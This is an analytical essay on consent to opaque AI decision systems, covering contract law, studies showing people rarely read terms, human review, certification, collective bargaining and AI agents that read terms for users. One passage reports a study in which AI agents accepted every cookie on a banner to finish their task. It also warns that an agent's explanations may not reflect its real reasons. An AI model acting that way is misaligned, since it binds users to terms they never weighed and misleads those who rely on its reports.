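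*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Some participants also added biases of their own.

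Workplace pressures can make people defer more to an algorithm. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). Clerks had little time, and some feared that their supervisors would question a change, though the low rate might also mean only that the algorithm was good.

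A review by a person can involve very little scrutiny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had signed off on more than 300,000 denials over two months after software flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too short to read a medical file, though Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine care.

Reviewers' accuracy can depend on whether they see the system's answer before or after forming their own view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether defendants were guilty with the help of a system that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, they were less accurate if they saw its answer first. A company that wants a real review should therefore give the reviewer the file before the score, and choose someone who won't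 be penalized for disagreeing. It should also publish how often reviewers change the result and how well they do on test cases where the model is known to be wrong.

### Harm that a review can't undo

Some mistakes are easy to reverse. If a reviewer finds that the courier should have received €5 an hour instead of €2, the company can pay her the difference with interest. It is much harder to compensate a couple who lost a house because their mortgage approval came six weeks late, and impossible to restore a prostate after it has been removed.

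The less reversible the harm, the more control a person needs before the decision takes effect. A patient has this control when he can hear a recommendation and decline it. Islamic law gives buyers a similar option to inspect goods before keeping them. A loan applicant would have some of this control if the lender treated a rejection as provisional and had a person check the file before sending the rejection.

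Checking every refusal needn't cost much. The lender refuses 170 of 1,000 applicants. If a clerk spent 20 minutes on each refused file and cost the lender €30 an hour, the checks would cost €1,700, or €1.70 per applicant. Nobody would have to know about the right to appeal or find the energy to use it. The clerk would still have to be good at the job, because one who approved everybody would lend to the 80 people who would default as well as the 90 who would repay.

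Reversing a decision can also harm someone else. If an AI arbitrator wrongly awards a builder $34,000, the other company can recover the money only by taking it from the builder, who may already have used it to pay her workers. Both companies wanted finality when they signed, and an unlimited right to contest the award would take that away. They could instead agree that the award takes effect after ten days unless one of them asks a named surveyor to review it. That would give them more control than an ordinary arbitration clause, and they would choose the surveyor before either knew which of them would need a review.

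## Whether millions of people can consent

Two companies can pick a surveyor together because there are only two of them. A phone company with a million customers writes one set of terms for all of them, and most accept it without reading it. If a model will decide their complaints under one of the clauses, these customers don't know that the clause exists. They could learn that by reading the terms, but they still wouldn't know how the model decides. Courts have dealt with unread terms for at least a century, but they have much less experience with terms that remain obscure even after people read them.

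### Terms that bind people who don't read them

In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), the owner of a Welsh café signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading it. The machine soon jammed, but a clause in small print excluded all warranties, and an English court enforced the clause. Lord Justice Scrutton said that, without fraud or misrepresentation, it was "wholly immaterial" whether someone who signs a contract has read it. American courts often treat a click the same way. *Demystifying Legalese* (2024) cites a case in which a federal appeals court held a customer responsible for credit card fees he didn't know about. The fees were in online terms he hadn't read, though he had ticked a box saying he had.

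English courts require more notice of onerous terms when there is no signature. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), an advertising agency returned 47 photographic transparencies about two weeks late. The delivery note set a late fee of £5 a day for each, which came to £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the fee because the supplier hadn't done enough to draw attention to such an onerous term.

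*Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) quotes the American scholar Karl Llewellyn, who thought in 1960 that customers give "blanket assent" to a standard form rather than agreeing to its individual clauses, as long as the contents aren't unreasonable or indecent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2024) likewise says that a click means, at best, "I know I am agreeing to something, but I don't know to what".

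That could also describe advance agreement to an opaque system, but a court that took Llewellyn's approach would need evidence about the system, such as its error rates and who can correct it. A court can read an unread clause later and decide whether it is reasonable, but "Our system's decision is final" reads the same whether the system is wrong about 2% of people or 40%.

European courts have more detailed rules for reviewing standard terms. Under § 305c of the German Civil Code, a clause so unusual that the other side had no reason to expect it never becomes part of the contract, even between businesses. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that irrevocably binds her to provisions she had no real opportunity to see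 before she agreed, which seems to fit a promise to accept "whatever our current scoring rules say".

Courts can't review the price or main subject of a consumer contract for unfairness if the company has stated it in plain, intelligible language. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about a Hungarian mortgage in Swiss francs, the Court of Justice held that the borrower must be able to work out the economic consequences from clear criteria, and that grammatical clarity alone isn't enough. A term that lets an opaque model set the price later probably fails this test, so a court could review the term for fairness. The company could avoid the problem by showing the customer the price before she agrees, which would also remove the gharar.

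### How few people look

Some scholars think courts can leave standard terms alone because a few careful buyers protect everyone else. Under this "informed-minority hypothesis", sellers in a competitive market drop bad terms to keep the customers who read them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested the idea by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. If bad terms drove away all these readers, a seller would lose at most 0.2% of its shoppers.

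The software company PC Pitstop ran a less formal test by hiding a reward offer in its licence for users who read that far and got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people, undergraduates according to the law professor Jeff Sovern, to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About 74% chose a "quick join" button and skipped the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. About 98% missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

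No court would have handed over the children, and students may trust that researchers won't harm them. Still, the result makes it hard to say they were exercising a right not to know, since they had no idea what they were declining to read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch ran a later version with 500 people aged 50 or over. *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* found that 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ". York University's news site YFile reports that 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it.

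These experiments date from before most people used chatbots, and the newer evidence is mostly self-reported. PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) reports a commercial survey of 1,000 American adults, 92% of whom were worried about their personal data. Participants in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) rated how often they accepted terms before reading them, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and averaged 7.06. People probably overstate how much they read in such surveys. The NameDrop users who opened the privacy policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read.

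Clearer writing helps only if people see it. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) points out that a company can put a plain sentence under a heading such as "Your California Privacy Rights", which readers elsewhere will skip. A lender could disclose its use of a model in the same way, and very few applicants would find out.

### Ten minutes each

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policy of every website they visited once a year. The median policy among 75 popular websites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading all the policies would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. They valued that time at $3,534 a person and $781 billion for the whole country, compared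 with about $21 billion for all online advertising in the United States in 2007.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how McDonald and Cranor priced people's time. They valued an hour at work at $35.86 and an hour at home at $4.48, so $2,791 of the $3,534 comes from the third of sites that people first visited at work. The estimate of hours is more reliable, though a 2025 review, *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies*, still repeats their lower figure of 181 hours without adjusting for longer policies. By 2018 the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. At that length, the same 1,462 policies would take about 386 hours to read. The GDPR may have made policies longer, since *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024) cites a finding that they grew by around 25% worldwide after it.

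An explanation of an opaque system would add to this. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them spent ten minutes on an explanation of the model, that would take 200 million hours. Six model updates a year, each with a new explanation, would take 1.2 billion hours. Conversations with staff were among the best ways to improve understanding in the comprehension studies, but even one ten-minute conversation per user would take 100,000 full-time staff a year.

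Although these totals are enormous, six ten-minute explanations would take each user only an hour a year. Someone who relied on the model could reasonably spend that, but she couldn't spend an hour on each of 1,462 services. So the obstacle is the number of requests each person receives, rather than the number of people who must agree. Millions of people validly consent to vaccinations every year, because each of them has only one or two to think about.

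Having to ask millions of people is a poor excuse for weak consent to rare and serious decisions. Most people take out only a few mortgages, and ten minutes is little to ask before a mortgage or an operation. Requests do pile up for phone contracts, apps and cookies, but companies often change these services without asking. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to help personalise advertising from that December, and PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* reports that users couldn't opt out.

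### Consent without the magic

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues that individual consent to the use of data can't scale, however carefully a legislature defines it. American companies commonly post a notice and treat silence as agreement, although silence doesn't show whether people agree. Under the GDPR, consent requires an active yes, so thousands of organisations ask for one, and people click to dismiss the request. Solove thinks the GDPR's approach is in one way more dangerous, because a company with a documented yes may feel entitled to do more with the data.

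Asking for consent less often can leave people agreeing to things they have not considered. American video companies once needed a customer's consent each time they disclosed what she had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and since 2013 a single consent has been able to cover everything she watches for two years. She gets fewer requests, but when she agrees she may be thinking of comedies and not of the one film she would rather keep private. Advance agreement to a model's decisions has the same weakness, since the person is likely to picture ordinary cases.

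Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. On the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, Solove writes that after a quarter of a century of studying privacy he still can't make thoughtful choices about his own data. To do so, he would have to question the engineers and inspect the algorithms and contracts of thousands of organisations.

He would keep consent all the same. Some people want to trade their data for discounts, and a government that overrode every badly informed choice would control too much of their lives. But he would treat most consent to data use as "murky", a weak permission that regulators could declare invalid. A company that relied on it would have four duties:

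- to ask in a way that suits the risk;
- to respect people's reasonable expectations;
- to put their interests before its own;
- to avoid unreasonable risks to them or to society.

Even if the arrangement has to be good for people whether or not they understand it, asking for their agreement still matters, mostly because it lets them refuse. Someone may turn down a fair and well-tested scoring model because she dislikes being scored, and a regulator who approved the model couldn't make that choice for her. But being able to refuse is worth something only if she can get a phone or a loan some other way.

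Solove limits his argument to data privacy, and it does not apply to every opaque decision. Two builders who agree to an AI arbitrator can read the clause, pay a lawyer to explain it and refuse to sign. Their consent may fail for other reasons, but not because they had too many agreements to read.

### Four ways to respond

Levinson and Pozen think consent is failing across American law, from plea bargains to treaties, and they sort the usual responses into four.

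Lawmakers most often lower the standard for consent, as courts do when they count a click as agreement. Levinson and Pozen recognize reasons for this, since even poor consent may roughly reflect what people want, and a strict standard would make the validity of many ordinary transactions uncertain. But a lower standard also gives the company the full legal benefit of consent that everyone knows is defective.

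A second response is to abandon consent and regulate the activity directly. For example, a legislature could ban the use of certain data in credit scores, even if applicants agree to it. Levinson and Pozen find this most attractive where consent is mainly a means to some other end and isn't achieving it. They see data privacy as one such case, but say that contract law without consent wouldn't be recognisable as contract law.

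Credit scoring looks more like data privacy. The phone customer wants a contract and a fair assessment, and an inspector could do more to secure both than her click does. Arbitration and surgery are different, because a private arbitrator has only the power the parties give her, and the body belongs to the patient. Abandoning consent would therefore take away much of what the builders and the patient care about, but little of what the phone customer wants.

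Lawmakers can also strengthen the rules on consent, as the EU did with the GDPR. Levinson and Pozen judge that such reforms have had limited success because the imbalance of power between the parties remains. They prefer the fourth response, changing the background conditions, either by weakening dominant companies or by helping people bargain together.

More competition would help the phone customer only if the competitors judged her differently. A rule requiring each company to consider other evidence on request might help her more than another company that buys the same score.

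### Checking a system once for everybody

When millions of people study the same system, nearly all of their work is duplicated. If OpenAI's users each spent ten minutes studying a model, they would use 200 million hours in total. A team of 20 testing it for a year would use about 40,000 hours, one five-thousandth as many, and would learn far more.

McDonald and Cranor borrow a distinction from the economics of advertising that shows why certification suits opaque systems. Buyers can check some features of a product before buying it, such as its colour, and others only by using it. Some features, such as how nutritious a food is, they can't check even after using it without a label. A model's error rate is of this last kind. An applicant who is refused a loan doesn't know whether a better model would also have refused her, or how often this one is wrong. A certificate would let her compare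 lenders before she applied.

She still has some basis for choosing between systems, but she can no longer apply her own standard of what is good enough. A certifier might pass a lender's model because it wrongly refuses only 10% of good payers overall, even though a newcomer to the country who would repay faces a 40% risk of being wrongly refused. The certificate would have to give separate figures for groups such as newcomers and lapse when the lender replaced the model.

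Certifiers also need a reason to be strict. In the 1990s, American regulators had great hopes for privacy seals, which private organisations awarded to websites. McDonald and Cranor cite a study which found that companies with seals from TRUSTe, one of the main providers, typically had less protective policies than companies without them. Perhaps the companies that most needed to reassure people were the keenest to get a seal. A public body, or a certifier that pays compensation when a system it passed proves defective, would have more to lose by being lenient.

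### A duty of loyalty

People already let others make decisions for them that they can't assess, when those others have a duty to act in their interest. A client rarely understands everything her lawyer does, but the lawyer isn't allowed to secretly work for the other side. Solove and several other scholars would impose a similar duty on companies that hold people's data.

Such a duty lets a person trust the decider's aims without following its reasoning, which is one of the best reasons for delegating. But it gives her no control over particular decisions, and a loyal decider can still be incompetent. The duty also fits some relationships much better than others. A doctor can put her patient first, but a lender that did this for every applicant would go out of business, and an arbitrator has to be loyal to neither side. Pozen himself, writing with Lina Khan in 2019, doubted that a company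 whose directors answer to shareholders could serve its users loyally when its profits come from exploiting their data.

A narrower duty would be more realistic for companies whose interests conflict with those of the affected person. They could pursue their own interests, but they couldn't use against her what she had to tell them. The courier company could still bargain over pay, but not by estimating how little she would take from how quickly she accepts shifts, since she has to reveal that in order to work.

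### Agreeing as a group

A union could also protect the courier by hiring an expert to examine the pay model, which she can't afford to do alone. If the examination cost €20,000 and the union had 5,000 members, each would pay €4. The union could also threaten a strike, whereas her leaving would hardly affect the company. German law already gives works councils, which employees elect, a say over technical systems that monitor workers' performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an employer's use of AI has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense.

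Bargaining as a group gets members better terms by limiting what each of them can decide. Levinson and Pozen call this a "consent–consent tradeoff". For example, American public-sector unions used to collect fees from nonmembers who benefited from the union's negotiations. In *Janus* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that these workers had to consent to the fees individually, which protected each worker's choice but weakened their ability to decide as a group.

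Couriers would face this conflict too. If the pay model overpaid 500 of the 5,000, a union that got rid of the model would make those 500 worse off, and they might never have agreed to that. They could vote against the union's leaders, but they would still have to accept the result.

Some agreements let the group set minimum terms and leave the final decision to each member. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made such deals with two voice-synthesis companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can opt in or out and have some say over how their voices are used, although *Can AI be Consentful?* finds it unclear how far this can protect them. The arrangement works best when the union's terms are good enough that actors don't need to study them before opting in, and when actors who opt out can still find work.

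Most people who apply for phones and loans have no union. A consumer organisation could negotiate for them, but it would have little to threaten the company with, and most applicants wouldn't have chosen it.

### Preferences a machine can read

People could also state their wishes once and let software repeat them. In the early 2000s, a standard called P3P let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but few users had heard of it. Do Not Track, a later browser setting, signaled to sites that the user didn't want to be tracked, but neither American nor European law required sites to comply.

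According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would legally require services to respect preferences that people set in a browser or device, once technical standards exist.

A preference that someone sets in a quiet moment may reflect her wishes better than a click on a banner that covers the article she wants to read. Solove objects that although software can easily refuse everything, most choices about data require weighing a risk against a benefit in context. He is right about those choices, but some preferences about opaque systems are simpler because they concern facts known to whoever deploys the system. "Don't use my location" and "have a person check any refusal" don't require anyone to understand the model. A law could require lenders to accept both.

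Without a law, companies may ignore the signal. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Anumati* (2026) cites a survey of 30 AI agents in which the developers of only 6 explicitly said their crawlers respected the file.

### AI agents that read the terms

Unlike P3P, an AI agent can read ordinary legal prose and judge it in context. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that makes routine choices based on a profile of the user, passes risky or unclear ones to the user, and keeps its reasoning for the user to review. He rejects full automation because an agent may make things up and its decisions may be opaque.

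In an invented example, such an agent handles all 1,462 sites and passes 2% of them, or 29, to the user. At ten minutes each, these take her about five hours a year instead of 244. But if the agent misjudges 1% of the other 1,433, she will have agreed to about 14 things she would have refused, and she won't know which.

Early AI agents handled consent requests poorly. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on a cookie banner that blocked the page until they made a choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted everything in all ten trials, and GPT-4o did so in eight. None opened the detailed settings. All three refused a banner full of crude pressure, such as a warning that the offer was about to expire. These models are now old, and their successors may choose better. But the test shows how an agent focused only on finishing its task can copy the human habit of clicking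 through consent requests.

The agent may be a second opaque system. A borrower who lets an agent choose her lender agrees in advance to its choice, and the agent then agrees in advance to whatever the lender's model decides. She can't follow either step. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes hypothetical agents that act as fiduciaries for writers and artists and negotiate with other machines in microseconds, too fast for anyone to supervise. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a single request can also set off a chain of actions by several services and agents. A user who approved the request may therefore not know what followed.

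An agent that reads everything could even leave its user worse off in court. The law generally treats what a human agent learns on someone's behalf as known to that person. The flooring subcontractor's software might read a warning that the AI arbitrator handles handwriting badly, classify it as unimportant and accept the clause. If courts applied the same rule to software, the main contractor could argue that the subcontractor had knowingly accepted the risk. A subcontractor that had read nothing could at least try to plead mistake. Courts should probably treat the user as knowing only the warnings that the software passed on, unless the user had told it to withhold warnings.

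This kind of delegation is easier to defend when the user has set limits she understands. She might let the agent accept any phone contract under €15 a month, but never an arbitration clause or the use of health data. *Anumati* adds that she must be able to find out which terms the agent agreed to, which clauses it considered and why. Ordinary records can show the terms and clauses, but the agent's explanation may not reflect its actual reasons, so she should rely more on the records and on a right to cancel.

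Who supplies the agent also matters. One that a phone company offers for free might recommend that company's terms. An independent agent with 50 million users could provide the informed minority that Bakos and colleagues couldn't find. If it steered its users away from lenders that hide their error rates, those lenders would have a strong reason to publish the rates. Its mistakes would also affect all its users, so somebody would need to test it as carefully as the systems it deals with.

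### People nobody asked

None of these substitutes helps someone who isn't a party to the agreement. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, only the driver has accepted the manufacturer's terms. In *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, Green (2023) uses this example to argue that society as a whole should decide which AI risks to accept. Green, director of technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, thinks that otherwise the manufacturers' lawyers will decide, with forms that place the risk on users and leave out everyone else.

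Harm to outsiders can be less visible than a car accident. If most drivers let an insurer track them in return for a discount, the insurer may assume that those who refuse have something to hide, and may charge them more. Each driver who agreed has then made refusal more expensive for the rest. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor describes generative AI as an experiment on society and objects that much current regulation makes individuals, the subjects of the experiment, responsible for safety.

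Green accepts that nobody could give a detailed consent form to everyone in the United States, so he turns to elected representatives. Even if everyone could be given a form, any one person could block a new system that needed everyone's consent. If each of a town's 10,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

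A majority vote removes the need for everyone to agree, but for the same reason it isn't each person's consent. Consent waives only the rights of the person who gives it. If 60% of a town's voters choose to allow self-driving cars, a pedestrian who voted against them hasn't waived anything, and neither has a child who couldn't vote. That the pedestrian consented by continuing to live there is a weak argument. David Hume answered a similar one in 1748 by comparing such a resident to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

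The vote may still authorise the cars. Many philosophers think governments can legitimately tax people and set speed limits without asking each person, if the procedure is fair and people can later change the decision. Such a procedure gives residents some of the control that consent is supposed to provide, since they can hear the evidence, campaign and vote out officials who decide badly. But each resident has only a tiny share of that control, and a permanent minority may never win.

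American rules on emergency research distinguish consulting a community from obtaining a patient's consent. Researchers may sometimes enrol people who are unable to consent, such as patients in cardiac arrest, but they must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and tell the public about it. Regulators call this an *exception* from informed consent and don't claim that the community has consented for the patient.

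The distinction also affects who pays when something goes wrong. Consent shifts risk to the person who gives it, so a manufacturer might argue that a driver who knowingly accepted the car's limits should bear some of the loss. It can't make that argument against a pedestrian who never accepted them. A town that votes to allow the cars on its streets can still fairly require the people who profit from them to compensate anyone the cars hit.
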